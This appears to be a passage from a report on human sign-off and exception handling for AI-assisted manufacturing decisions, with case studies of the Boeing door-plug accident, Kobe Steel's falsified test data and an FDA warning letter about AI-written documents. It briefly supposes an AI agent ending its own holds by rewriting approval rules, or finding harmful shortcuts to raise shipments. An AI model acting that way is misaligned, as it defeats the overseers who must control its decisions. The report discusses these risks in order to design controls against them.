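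Countersigning suits decisions whose evidence is mostly on paper, such as whether the right engineer approved a concession. It is a poor substitute for inspection. A reviewer who reads "no cracks found" in a complete, well-written report can't tell whether the inspector looked in the right place, and an AI system can produce equally tidy reports about good and bad work.

### A system that requires notes for rejection

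The approval screen can also push a reviewer towards one answer. *Semantic Graph Unification for Industrial Digital Threads* (Chethan, 2026) describes software that combines data from 11 simulated factory systems, including production, purchasing and maintenance records. The software stores the data in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and runs statistical tests to find problems such as a supplier with a high reject rate or a sensor with no alarm.

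The software presents each finding on a card with its evidence, an estimate of the financial impact, and recommended actions. A reviewer can approve, reject or defer the finding, but the software requires her to write notes if she rejects it. According to Chethan, this requirement discourages people from dismissing inconvenient findings by reflex, and the notes can later help train software to separate real signals from spurious ones.

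Chethan doesn't mention requiring an explanation for approval. If none is required, approving is easier than rejecting. Suppose a reviewer has 40 cards, and approving a card takes 10 seconds while rejecting one takes three minutes. She can approve them all in under seven minutes, but rejecting ten and approving the rest would take 35. Reviewers can also process several medium- or low-severity findings at once, which may make approval even faster.

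There is a good argument for the asymmetry. Many of these findings are warnings, and wrongly dismissing a warning resembles clearing a defective board. A production manager who wants to ignore evidence of a bad supplier should have to say why. But approving a finding also accepts its recommendations, which can include rerouting work or quarantining material. Safety findings may lead to changed alarms or a process shutdown. A reviewer who agrees that a supplier is performing badly but thinks the proposed remedy is wrong has no obvious option, since deferring is for valid findings whose action has to wait for more data.

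The missing approval notes would also weaken the training data. A later model could learn why experts rejected certain findings, but it could not distinguish a considered approval from a hurried one. A fairer design would ask for a short reason for both approvals and rejections. For approvals, the reviewer could select the evidence she checked and confirm each recommended action separately. If long notes were compulsory, reviewers would probably just write "OK" or "agreed".

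Every card traces its data back to the original sources, which is valuable to reviewers. When Chethan blocked the tools that combine data from several systems, the software found only 5 of the 16 problems that the developers had placed in the simulated data. A reviewer with access only to the quality database would presumably struggle to verify many of the other 11. These tests measured the software rather than the reviewers, so they don't show whether the notes rule changes anyone's decisions. The current version also lacks access controls on approvals, which Chethan says a production version would need, so an "approved" status is weaker than a sign-off until they are added.

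### Is sign-off mostly a ritual?

Critics of human approval have a strong case. A reviewer who sees the AI's decision, works from the same image and rarely finds an error may add almost nothing, while her signature reassures everyone else. Manufacturing Today argues that putting a person into every workflow can simply move the risk from an automated decision to an overloaded employee. Research on AI oversight does little to settle whether the critics are right. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of ways to put responsible AI into practice across many industries. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic production settings or in an organisation's approval process.

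The cost can also be hard to justify. Suppose a reviewer at the pump-board plant checks every board the AI system passes, about 9,900 out of 10,000, at $2 each. The system has missed 5 of 100 defective boards. An independent reviewer who catches 80% of those finds 4, at about $4,950 per defect. If her misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the system's, she finds 1.4 on average, at about $14,000 each. In either case, the review isn't worthwhile if a missed defect costs $500, but it is if one could destroy a $50,000 pump.

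The defence of sign-off is that these numbers depend on how the plant organises the review. In this example, independence alone makes the reviewer almost three times as useful. If she also gathers her own evidence, such as a new measurement, she can find defects that the original photograph doesn't show. See and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which people, sensors and computers typically did better together than any of them did alone.

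Workload matters because reviewers can't sustain their attention indefinitely. In See's experiment, inspectors rated the task as demanding, mainly because of the mental effort. See and colleagues report that inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and make false calls when they have too much, and they cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection. A plant that can't meet these conditions for every board would do better to reserve the second tier for decisions where a mistake is very expensive or dangerous. Manufacturing Today similarly advises having people review the cases where their judgement improves the outcome, with enough context to challenge the AI's recommendation.

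## Handling exceptions

Even a well-organised second tier leaves some cases unresolved, for example when a camera fails, two tests contradict each other, or the only person authorised to sign is unavailable. A plant can't predict every case, but it can decide beforehand what happens to the item in the meantime, who must resolve the case, and by when.

### Seven kinds of exception

The pump-board plant might sort its exceptions like this:

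| Exception | Trigger | Default state |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Neither the AI system nor the inspector can classify a board | Hold the board |
| Input outside the approved scope | A new supplier or material, or an image unlike the training data | Hold the item and ignore the AI verdict |
| Sensor or system failure | A missing, frozen or impossible reading, or a failed test with a known defect | Stop loading boards, and hold those made since the last good test |
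| Conflicting tests | Two working tests give different answers | Hold the item |
| Disagreement between person and model | The inspector wants to release a board but can't check the AI system's reason for rejecting it | Hold the board |
| Request to depart from specification | Someone asks to use or ship a nonconforming item | Hold the item |
| Absent approver | Nobody with authority answers in time | Keep the current state and call the deputy |

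Each kind also needs an owner, a time limit and a condition for closing the case. The limits here are only illustrations.

| Exception | Owner | Time limit | Evidence needed | What closes the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Senior inspector | End of shift | A microscope view or new measurement | Her signed verdict |
| Outside scope | Quality engineer | One working day | What changed, and results of manual inspection | A signed disposition, and a decision on whether to extend the scope |
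| Sensor or system failure | Quality technician | 15 minutes to respond | Fault log and time of the last good test | A passed test after repair, and re-inspection of the held boards |
| Conflicting tests | Test engineer | Four hours | Both raw results, calibration records and a different kind of test | An explanation of the conflict and a signed disposition |
| Disagreement | Senior inspector | Two hours | The original evidence from both sides | Her signed decision, with a reason |
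| Departure from specification | Design engineer | Five working days | Measurements, quantity affected and likely effect in use | A signed concession, or a refusal and another disposition |
| Absent approver | Quality duty manager | 30 minutes | Call log and duty roster | A signature from the approver or an authorised deputy |

The owner keeps the case moving but may lack the authority to settle it. The duty manager, for instance, can phone people during the night but isn't allowed to release any boards. When a time limit runs out, the case goes to someone else and the item stays on hold.

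The review threshold sends low-confidence boards to an inspector, who can judge most of them. A board becomes an exception when she can't tell whether it should pass either. If her screen has no third option besides "pass" and "fail", she will have to guess. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft on AI in drug manufacturing from an international group of medicines inspectorates, proposes that manufacturers consider a similar option for models, flagging the outcome as "undecided" when a model's confidence is very low.

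Warnings that an input is outside the approved scope can come from people as well as the model. For example, the purchasing department may know about a supplier's new black coating weeks before the first black board reaches the camera. The draft annex also calls for manufacturers to assess any change to the physical objects a model uses as input and decide whether to retest the model.

A sensor can also fail without an error message, for example when a camera's lamp slowly dims. The plant can catch this by regularly running a board with a known defect past the camera. At 10,000 boards per eight-hour shift, if the camera finds the defect at 02:00 and misses it at 06:00, the 5,000 boards inspected between those tests may have undetected defects. Hourly tests would cut that number to 1,250.

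When a board's test results conflict, repeating the failed test until the board passes can let a defect through. If a test misses 20% of defects and its errors are independent between runs, a defective board has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three runs. The record should therefore keep every result, and the deciding test should use a different method.

If a case fits two classes, the stricter default applies. If it fits none, the item goes on hold and the quality duty manager is responsible for it.

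These rules don't catch mistakes in cases that trigger none of them. ISPE (2025), a society of pharmaceutical engineers, objected to wording in the draft annex that could lead manufacturers to review every output of some less thoroughly tested models. It preferred automated monitoring that sends experts only the cases flagged by preset thresholds. That would save a lot of work, but a plant would still need random checks to find mistakes to which the model assigned high confidence.

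### Machines may stop, people release

The defaults above mostly follow one rule: a machine may stop a line or hold an item, but only a person may release either one. A mistaken stop wastes time, but someone will usually notice it within minutes, whereas a mistaken release may go unnoticed until a pump fails.

The rule applies only once there is a hold, so the AI system can still pass thousands of ordinary boards a day. Software that clears flagged boards before an operator sees them fits the rule only if the plant treats the first flag as provisional, and the quality department should sign off on that choice. An alarm that resets itself when a reading returns to normal breaks the rule, because it can restart a machine with an intermittent fault. The machine should stay stopped until a person has looked at the cause and reset the alarm.

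Machines that stop themselves are much older than AI. In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, whose family later founded the carmaker Toyota, developed a power loom that stopped when the weft, the crosswise thread, broke. Toyota traces its principle of *jidoka*, or "automation with a human touch", to his looms. The equipment stops when it detects an abnormality, and a display board called an *andon* signals for someone to deal with it, so nobody has to watch a machine that is working properly.

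Workers on Toyota's assembly lines can also raise the alarm, and according to Toyota UK's *Andon*, every worker may stop the line over a threat to quality. In the procedure quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), a worker pulls a rope or pushes a button, which lights a numbered lamp, and a supervisor hurries to that station. The line keeps moving to the next "fixed position", the point at the end of one complete job, and stops there only if they haven't solved the problem. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) describes an early version in which the light was yellow while the team tried to recover and turned red when the line stopped.

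The supervisor has a short time to prevent the stop, and if nobody comes, the line stops. By contrast, an approval system that treats silence as consent lets the AI's decision go ahead when nobody responds.

GE Appliances uses AI to stop the line at its Roper plant in Georgia, NPR's *'It can outthink me'* reported in September 2026. Cameras and sensors there check the assembly of ovens and other appliances. If a camera spots an anomaly, such as the wrong gasket on an oven, the system shuts down that part of the line and plays loud music. The music calls staff to the problem, as the lamp does at Toyota. NPR doesn't report who may restart the line, which is the part of the rule that protects customers.

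### What false stops cost

GE's vice president of manufacturing told NPR that halting one assembly line costs between $300 and $500 a minute. Stopping only part of a line may cost less, at least until the neighbouring stations run out of parts or space.

Whether a stop is worth that much depends on whether the fault will repeat. Suppose each oven with the wrong gasket costs $150 to fix later. If someone has filled a bin with the wrong gaskets, every oven will be faulty, and the stop pays for itself once it prevents six to ten faulty ovens. If a worker picked up a single stray gasket, it is cheaper to hold that oven and let the line run. A plant could hold the first faulty oven, call someone, and stop the line if the next one has the same fault. A fault that could injure a worker should stop the line the first time.

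Even accurate cameras can cause many false stops because they make so many checks. If a line builds 500 ovens a shift and cameras check 20 features on each, they make 10,000 checks. One false alarm per 1,000 checks would stop the line ten times a shift. At three minutes each, those stops would together cost $9,000 to $15,000.

People will look for ways around a system like that. They may loosen its limits, cover a sensor, or press "reset" without looking. Amazon Web Services' guidance on changes to AI agents, *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, likewise warns that requiring human sign-off for every change, regardless of risk, creates bottlenecks and gives people a reason to bypass the process.

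A worker deciding whether to pull the rope faces more personal pressure. Lean Blog points out that the consequences of pulling it are immediate and traced to the worker, while the consequences of not pulling it come later and fall on someone else. The supervisor's reaction when the worker was wrong matters most, especially the second time in a row. This is a consultant's judgement rather than a measurement, as is AWS's warning, but both are plausible.

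A plant can make secret bypasses less tempting by offering an official one. If a camera keeps stopping the line when nothing is wrong, a quality engineer could sign an approval to switch it off until the end of the shift, provided a person inspects every oven at that station. Engineers can then use the log of false stops to decide which cameras to fix first.

### When holding is unsafe

A circuit board can wait on a shelf for a week until someone approves the next step, but a chemical reaction continues during the wait. In a continuous process, material keeps flowing in and out, and some reactions produce heat even after the feed stops. Freezing every valve until an engineer signs off could therefore let the reactor overheat. If its temperature is rising by 2 °C a minute and the danger point is 30 °C away, the plant has 15 minutes to act, so a 30-minute time limit for approval is too long.

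The plant therefore needs separate defaults for the product and the process. Depending on the chemistry, the safe course may be to cut the feed while cooling and stirring continue, or to keep running slowly and divert the output into a separate tank. Any diverted output stays on hold until someone releases it, but either change to the process goes ahead without waiting for approval. Process engineers have to choose the safe state in advance and test it. The protective shutdown system should work independently of the AI system, which must have no way to delay it.

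On a circuit board line, the machine should likewise stop loading new boards, let those already in the soldering oven come out, and then hold them.

Some materials also spoil while they wait. If a mixed adhesive hardens within an hour, a four-hour limit amounts to a decision to scrap it. Scrapping it may be right, but someone should make that decision deliberately.

### A flagged batch at night

At 01:10, the AI system flags a batch of 400 finished pump boards because a gauge reads the protective coating as too thin on 60 of them. A truck is due to collect the batch at 06:00. The software puts the whole batch on hold, attaches the readings and calls the quality engineer who has to sign off, but she hasn't answered by 01:40.

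The plant could let the system approve the batch, keep holding it until she arrives at 08:00, or call a deputy. Suppose one in four such alarms is right, each thin-coated board costs $500 if it ships, and a late delivery costs $8,000. A deputy can remeasure the boards with a hand gauge for $300, and we assume for now that the result is correct.

| Choice | What happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
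| Automatic approval | The batch ships unchecked, with a 25% chance of 60 bad boards | $7,500 |
| Continued hold | The batch misses the truck | $8,000 |
| Deputy | A good batch ships on time, and a bad one stays | $2,300 |

The deputy is by far the cheapest choice. Even if she released one in five bad batches, the expected cost would rise only to $3,400.

Automatic approval is slightly cheaper than waiting, so a production manager could plausibly argue for it at 05:30. But if the coating is too thin, shipping the boards requires a concession, which neither a timer nor the AI system has the authority to grant. The $500 is also an average that leaves out pump failures that injure someone. And once people learn that a batch is released if nobody responds, anyone under pressure to ship has a reason not to wake the engineer.

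AWS allows automatic approval on timeout only for low-risk changes and sends higher-risk changes to a backup approver. Its reason is that a change that waits several days for an absent approver may be bypassed or forgotten. However, the guidance covers changes to software agents, and its examples of low-risk changes are minor edits to a prompt or to logging settings. AWS also tells teams to test their rollback procedures every quarter. A team can reverse such edits in minutes, but a manufacturer can't undo a shipment that way once the truck has left.

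In a factory, a similarly low-risk request might be to move a floor-cleaning job by a day. If managers would let that go ahead when nobody answers, they may as well let the software decide and inform someone. If they keep the timeout, the system should record the request as "approved by timeout" and leave out the name of the manager who didn't respond.

The software also has to distinguish a pause from an escalation. In Tallam's design for AI agents, a pause can have a timeout after which the agent resumes, but after an escalation the agent resumes only when the person or system with higher authority responds. A request to release a batch should be an escalation. If a developer configures it as a pause with a five-hour timeout, the boards could leave at 06:10 without anyone's approval.

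A deputy's authority needs limits too. Tallam forbids open-ended delegation between agents, so long-running authority must be renewed regularly, with each renewal recorded. This practice also suits human deputies. The quality engineer might authorise a deputy from 22:00 to 06:00 to release batches that pass remeasurement, but not to approve concessions. The deputy signs under her own name and never with the engineer's password. She can't be the night production supervisor, who needs batches released to fill a truck.

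If the deputy doesn't answer either, the batch stays on hold. The gauge read the other 340 boards as good, but they are held too because the gauge is in doubt. The production supervisor can still phone the customer, book a later truck, or ask whether a partial delivery would help. These steps don't require authority over quality and may reduce the $8,000.

### Emergency overrides

An emergency override lets a person act without the usual sign-off when waiting, even for a deputy, would cause harm. Suppose a reactor is heating up, and the software has held a request to open a spare cooling valve because that normally requires an engineer's signature. The operator should be able to open the valve at once and explain afterwards.

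According to AWS, people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies. The official override should therefore be quicker than any unofficial one. A single button and a spoken reason may be enough at the time, with a written account afterward.

An emergency override should cover only actions that protect people, equipment or the environment. For example, an operator could use it to open a valve when a process overheats, but not to release the overheated product for shipment. Everything made during the emergency should go on hold. A late delivery is not an emergency. The override should expire when the danger ends, or at the end of the shift unless someone renews it. The next working day, someone who took no part in the decision should review what happened.

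The AI system shouldn't be able to give itself more authority by declaring an emergency. The plant should approve in advance any protective action the system may need to take alone, such as cutting the feed. The reviewer should ask why the operator needed the override. If operators use an override to open the same valve every month, either the required signature is unnecessary or the reactor has a cooling problem.

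### When the same exception keeps coming back

A plant could review any cause that produces three exceptions within 30 days. It would have to group exceptions by cause rather than by class, since one loose camera bracket can cause a low-confidence result, a conflict with the electrical test and a disagreement with an inspector.

The outcomes of held items help show what needs to change. If most of the items turn out to be defective, the exception process is working and the manufacturing process needs correcting. If nearly all are good and people keep releasing them for the same reason, the rule is probably too strict or has a gap. If similar items get different decisions, the specification may be unclear, and a new approval rule would formalize the ambiguity without resolving it.

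Suppose the plant holds 40 boards with the new black coating because they fall outside the model's approved scope, and inspectors find 39 of them good. The plant could retrain the model on black boards, test it on black boards not used in training, and extend the approved scope if it passes. Simply setting the software to accept black boards would be a mistake, because even if all 40 had been good, a true defect rate of 7% would still have been plausible.

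Repeated concessions need more care, because each one makes the next look normal. If a plant has asked twelve times to use brackets with 10.2 mm holes instead of the specified 10.0 mm, it could repair the drill or ask the designer to change the tolerance. The AI system should not treat the twelve approvals as evidence that 10.2 mm is acceptable, because each covered only particular brackets.

Toyota includes preventing recurrence in *jidoka* and reserves improvement for people because it holds that machines can't evolve further on their own. It is still sensible to have people approve new rules, even though Toyota's claim about machines looks dated now that vendors promise agents that retrain inspection models. An agent can count the exceptions, group them and draft a change, but if it could also approve the change, it could end its own holds by rewriting the rule that caused them.

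## Two factory failures outside the approval process

Exception rules work only if somebody reports the exception. In two well-documented factory failures, neither caused by AI, the rules existed but the cases never reached an honest review. Boeing workers opened part of an aircraft without creating the record that would have brought in an inspector. Kobe Steel employees altered test results so that metal outside its specification appeared to meet it.

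### How the door plug came off

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 was climbing away from Portland, Oregon, when a panel beside row 26 came off at about 14,830 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, in its report *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

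The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some airlines need an emergency exit. Twelve stops on the plug sit behind matching stops on the fuselage, so cabin pressure can't push the plug outwards. A mechanic has to slide the plug up until it clears the stops to open it. Four bolts normally prevent it from sliding.

This plug left the factory without its four bolts. It looked closed and held for about 150 flights while it gradually moved upwards by fractions of an inch, too little for a pilot to notice in a preflight check. Michigan Public (2025) reports that, according to investigators, even one of the bolts could have prevented the accident.

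### From five rivets to an open plug

The supplier Spirit AeroSystems delivered the fuselage on 31 August 2023 with the plug installed and, according to its records, bolted. The next day, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug. They recorded a nonconformity, and Spirit's staff at Renton took on the rework.

The second tier worked at this stage. On 6 September, a mechanic and a quality inspector working for Spirit recorded the rivets as replaced, but Boeing's quality staff found that someone had only painted over the old ones. Spirit later explained that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another. On 8 September, Spirit recorded the damage as acceptable, and Boeing rejected that entry too. The reviewers could reject both entries because the rivets had an open case.

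To reach the rivets, someone had to open the plug, which only Boeing's own workers could do. Managers discussed the job in the Shipside Action Tracker, a tool for messages about production problems, and by 17 September they had escalated it to the highest of three levels. That evening, someone wrote in the tracker that if the job needed a removal, the removal record had to be written first. At 07:00 the next morning, someone wrote that a mechanic was opening the "door", and the case dropped back a level. But the tracker was not a production record, so neither entry changed the plug's official status or brought in an inspector.

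Someone had opened the plug by 10:53 on 18 September. The door team member who usually did this job was on leave that day and the next. A team lead on duty told the NTSB that he had never opened a plug and didn't have the tools.

By 18:39 on 19 September, someone had closed the plug again, during a shift when no door staff were working. Workers discussing how to put the interior back shared a photograph of it, in which three of the four bolt positions are empty and the fourth is out of view. Nobody who gave evidence to the investigation said they knew who had opened the plug or who had finally closed it.

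### The record that nobody created

Boeing required a removal record whenever someone disturbed an installation that inspectors had already accepted. Opening the plug clearly required one. The record would have cancelled the earlier acceptance in Boeing's production software and listed the steps for restoring the plug, with the signatures each step needed. An inspector would have had to give the final sign-off.

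Without that record, the software still treated the plug as finished. It contained no job for closing the plug, so it sent nothing to an inspector, and the hold that should have kept the aircraft from moving on never began.

An inspector gave a final sign-off on 20 September, but it was for the job that had uncovered the bad rivets. She told the NTSB that she had checked for a signature on every rivet step but had not looked at the aircraft. By then, interior panels covered the plug. Her check could not have revealed the missing bolts, because no step listed them.

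Boeing also misused a "short stamp", which marks a job as partly complete. Workers had stamped all but the last step of the same job without clearly defining what remained. The NTSB concluded that a correct short stamp might have given someone a chance to notice the missing bolts, but it would not have replaced the removal record.

After the accident, Boeing searched its records and found 62 earlier occasions since 2018 when workers had opened or removed a plug, all with the proper paperwork. This is weak reassurance, because records can't show openings that nobody recorded. The physical inspections are better evidence. They covered 169 of the 171 aircraft under the emergency order, and every inspected plug had its four bolts. Either unrecorded openings were rare, or workers who skipped the record usually put the bolts back.

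### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the accident was Boeing's "failure to provide adequate training ..." to ensure that workers could consistently follow its removal process. It did not attribute the accident to one mechanic's carelessness.

The removal instruction was more than 50 pages long, with links to other instructions, and it listed more situations that didn't need a record than ones that did. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. One executive explained that when workers failed to follow it, the company added clarifications, which made it more complex. Boeing also sent 12 quality alerts about the instruction from 2020 to 2023.

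All the door team members investigators interviewed had created removal records before, but four of the five had never opened a plug and had less than two years' experience with 737 doors. Someone therefore had to recognise that the familiar rule about removal records also applied to the rare job of opening a plug.

The NTSB also found that weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, contributed to the accident. In the year to September 2023, FAA audits at Renton produced 68 alleged violations, none of which specifically mentioned the removal instruction. But some FAA inspectors knew that the instruction had a history of problems.

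In November 2024, the FAA approved Boeing instructions that add a bolt inspection for every new aircraft with door plugs. This is a stronger control than another alert because the inspection takes place whether or not anyone has reported opening a plug. But an inspection on the production line could come too early, since 38 of the 62 recorded openings and removals took place after the aircraft had left the factory.

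### Concessions without the customer

Kobe Steel, then Japan's third-biggest steelmaker, disclosed its misconduct in October 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that about 4% of the aluminium and copper products the company had shipped in the year to August carried false claims that they met customers' specifications. The company first identified 525 affected customers. Outside lawyers then found new cases involving 163 customers, according to Kobe Steel (2018). The products included parts for aircraft, trains and cars.

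A supplier can legitimately sell off-specification metal by telling the customer what is wrong with it and asking for a concession, also called special acceptance. Kobe Steel's *Report on investigation into the causes* (2017) lists asking customers to ease their standards among the proper procedures employees should have followed.

Instead, when a test result fell short, employees judged from experience whether the metal was good enough, without consulting the customer, and then changed the figure on the test certificate. In effect, they decided to use the metal as it was and made it look as if no concession was necessary.

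They may often have been right about the metal, but they were in a poor position to know. Kobe Steel acknowledged that materials manufacturers have difficulty judging how nonconforming metal will affect a finished product.

Employees also falsified data in ways other than altering failed results. When a specification required measurements of two segments, some employees measured one and made up the other. Customers of a Thai subsidiary had ordered tensile tests, which pull a sample apart, but the subsidiary ran hardness tests instead. In a coating business, an instrument introduced in 2013 gave lower readings than the old one, so staff added the difference to its results. The customer therefore received figures the instrument had never produced, though the adjustment may have felt like calibration to staff.

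### Who took part

At the worst sites, the misconduct involved production, the quality control department that tested its products, and the quality assurance department that was supposed to check both. Kobe Steel found seven cases in its Japanese aluminium and copper operations that had lasted more than five years and involved either several departments or instructions from supervisors. In Lincoln Daily News' *Kobe Steel blames data scandal on focus on profit, lack of controls* (2017), an executive said some of the fabrication had gone on for ten years, but he couldn't say exactly when it began.

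Employees could move between manufacturing and quality, so someone who had altered data might later supervise the people checking it. They rarely moved between sites, so each site had few outsiders to question local habits.

Senior managers also knew about the misconduct. According to Kobe Steel, two executive officers had learned of it while working at the plants but never reported it to the head of their business. A third found out in April 2017 and chose to phase out the nonconforming products gradually. Two former executive officers had taken part directly before their promotions. Escalating the case inside the company would have achieved little if it had reached any of these five people.

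### Pressure and editable data

The plants had struggled to contribute to the group's profit. To win orders, they accepted specifications without properly checking whether their equipment could meet them. They then had to meet delivery dates with processes that could not reliably produce what they had promised.

Asking for consent also became harder over time. Customers rarely agreed to relax a specification they had already negotiated, and the affected products grew to several percent of annual sales, so confessing would have been very expensive. Employees came to treat the absence of complaints as acceptance, even though customers who received false certificates didn't know they had a reason to complain.

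Some plants made matters worse by setting internal standards stricter than their customers' specifications. The plants intended these standards as an early warning, but the standards also blocked shipment of products that met the customer's specification. As customers tightened their requirements, some products could no longer realistically meet the internal limits, and employees began to falsify the results. Holds on acceptable metal encouraged this workaround, as false stops do on a production line, and employees also used it for metal that did not meet the customer's specification.

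The data systems made this easy. Kobe Steel found that staff who collected test results could alter them, and that the manufacturing or quality assurance department could change results already in the system. Managers could request permission to edit the data or grant it to themselves.

The company found the misconduct by going back to the original measurements. After a subsidiary broke Japanese industrial standards law in 2016, head office extended its quality audits to cover customer specifications. In 2017 it had the group's sites compare their test reports with the underlying data, and customers' requirements with the instructions given to testers. The departments that tested or released products stayed out of the comparison as far as possible. The company still encountered interference at one plant.

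### Which controls would have helped

The two failures call for different controls. Boeing's record omitted a change to the aircraft, while Kobe Steel changed the record without changing the metal.

| Control | Missing bolts | Falsified metal data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical interlock | Yes, if it blocks the next step until all four bolts are in | No, because weak metal can fit as well as strong metal |
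| Locked test record | No, because nobody had created a record | Yes for altered results, but not for a badly run test |
| Independent release | Only if the inspector looks at the bolts | Yes, if the reviewer sees the original data and can refuse |
| Direct notice to the customer | Unlikely, because nobody had reported a problem | Yes, if the results bypass the people who might alter them |
| Another signature on the same paperwork | No | No |

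An interlock for the plug could be a fixture that prevents workers from installing the interior panel until the bolts are in place. The NTSB recommended that Boeing finish certifying a design improvement for the plugs and that airlines fit it to aircraft already in service. A plant could also use a cheap reminder, such as a bright tray with four marked slots that has to stay attached to the open plug. Michigan Public reports that investigators never found the bolts and believe someone threw them away.

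Locking test records would have addressed Kobe Steel's problem more directly. The company planned to send results straight from test machines to a server, lock them, and have software compare them with the customer's specification. Several people would check any results that still had to be entered by hand. These measures protect a result after the machine has produced it, but they can't show that the tester used a representative sample. Someone who controls the instrument's settings could also add a false correction before the data reach the server.

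The independence of quality assurance needs examination too. Kobe Steel separated quality assurance from manufacturing at its main aluminium and copper sites and had it report to each site's general manager. That manager probably also answers for output, so this change alone leaves some of the old pressure in place. The company also created a quality assurance department for the whole aluminium and copper business and planned an audit department at head office, both less exposed to delivery pressure.

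Notifying the customer directly would have made it harder to hide the missing consent. If the test machine sent every result to both the plant and the customer, a certificate altered by an employee would contradict the customer's copy. Customers might then reject more metal or demand lower prices, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to resist the arrangement, so the customer should ask for it in the contract.

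Kobe Steel's decision to use only the customer's standard for shipping is another useful control, even though it loosens a rule. A plant that wants an early warning can keep the stricter limit as an alarm for process engineers, as long as the alarm doesn't block good products from shipping.

### What carries over to AI-assisted decisions

The door plug failure applies most directly to AI decisions, because software can have the same fault whether a person or an AI system makes the first decision. Suppose the inspection system at the pump-board plant passes a board, and a technician later replaces a component. If the software keeps the old "pass", the board can ship without anyone checking the new joints. Any rework should automatically cancel the earlier verdict.

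Where possible, the event itself should trigger the review. A rework station could scan each board on arrival and place it on hold, so that the technician doesn't have to decide whether the work counts as an exception. Likewise, when an AI agent changes a machine setting, the change should create a change record that starts the review, not just a chat message.

A program that compared the tracker with the production software might have caught the gap at Renton on 18 September. That morning, the tracker contained a report that a mechanic was opening the plug, but the production software contained no removal record. This is easy to say in hindsight, and such a program could raise many false alarms over loosely worded messages. But it could look for exceptions that people had mentioned and never formally recorded.

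Altered data like Kobe Steel's would also undermine an AI system. A system that checks altered figures against a specification will approve bad metal, however good its model is. A model trained on years of altered certificates would also have too few failures in its training data and might learn to classify the plant's worst processes as normal. The plant therefore has to protect the original measurements before it automates the judgement. It should control who can edit the model's thresholds just as strictly, since a manager who can loosen a threshold without anyone else's approval has much the same power as one who can edit a result.

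The motives of Kobe Steel's employees are only an analogy for AI behavior. The employees had delivery targets, careers and supervisors who had done the same thing before them. An AI system trained to increase on-time shipments might also find harmful shortcuts, but this case provides no evidence of how likely that is. Boeing's training failures are also an imperfect analogy for software failures. If software lacks a trigger for calling a reviewer, an engineer has to add one, because retraining the inspection model won't.

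## What regulators require of human approval

At Boeing, nobody created the record that would have triggered an inspection. A drug manufacturer can break the law even with all its records in place if its quality unit hasn't reviewed them.

### AI-written documents at Purolea

In October 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. In its warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), FDA described how the firm used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written the firm's drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the templates workers follow to make each batch.

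The firm had also distributed its drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a process reliably makes a product to its specification. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

An omission like this is harder to catch than an error. A reviewer could find every line of an AI-written procedure correct and still not notice that a duty is missing. To find the gap, she has to check the documents for each duty in the regulation, which requires already knowing the regulation. A firm that relies on an AI agent because it lacks that knowledge can't do this review itself.

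### The quality unit's duty

The FDA based its AI finding on paragraph (c) of 21 CFR 211.22, a section of the US rules for drug manufacturing. That paragraph makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Paragraph (a) gives the unit the responsibility and authority to approve or reject materials and finished drugs, and the authority to review production records for errors. Paragraph (d) requires the unit to have written procedures and follow them.

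These rules date from 1978 and don't mention AI. The duty to approve a specification is the same whether a chemist, a consultant or a language model drafted it, so the FDA was able to find a violation under the existing rules.

The agency faulted the firm for not reviewing the documents for accuracy and compliance, so signing them unread would not have satisfied it.

If the firm resumes production and uses AI for work such as writing procedures, the FDA wants any output or recommendation from an AI agent "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit. In this report's terms, the AI agent is the first tier and the quality unit is the second. The firm must give the reviewer authority, so having an employee only proofread the text isn't enough.

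In a very small firm, the second tier may be a single person. FDA's 2006 guidance on quality systems accepts that one person can act as the quality unit in such an operation, but recommends that another qualified person periodically review the work. If the person acting as the quality unit also prompts the AI agent, they both request and approve the document. Periodic review seems even more useful when software writes the drafts.

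### What the AI finding does not cover

AI was a small part of what the FDA found at Purolea. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the plant, and a loading door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outside. The firm released products without testing them for microbes and relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The FDA also classified two products, for shingles and genital herpes, as unapproved new drugs.

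The letter shows that blaming the software is not a defence. Most of the problems it cites would have been violations even if the firm had never used AI, so it isn't evidence of how often AI-written documents lead to bad drugs, or even that they caused the other problems at this plant.

The finding also concerns documents rather than inspection verdicts, since the FDA's examples are procedures and specifications. The phrase "any output or recommendations" could be read to cover a camera system that passes or fails individual vials, but having a person clear every verdict would be impractical. At five seconds each, 100,000 vials would take about 139 hours.

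Under a narrower reading, which fits the regulation better, the quality unit approves the inspection procedure, including the model's limits, and then approves or rejects the batch. It doesn't have to approve each vial. This is an interpretation, and a warning letter to one firm has less authority than a regulation or a court decision.

### The scope of draft Annex 22

Draft Annex 22 proposes the "undecided" option mentioned earlier for models. The six-page draft would become part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), which inspectors use to judge plants. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, notes that manufacturers exporting to the EU are expected to meet its GMP rules wherever they operate.

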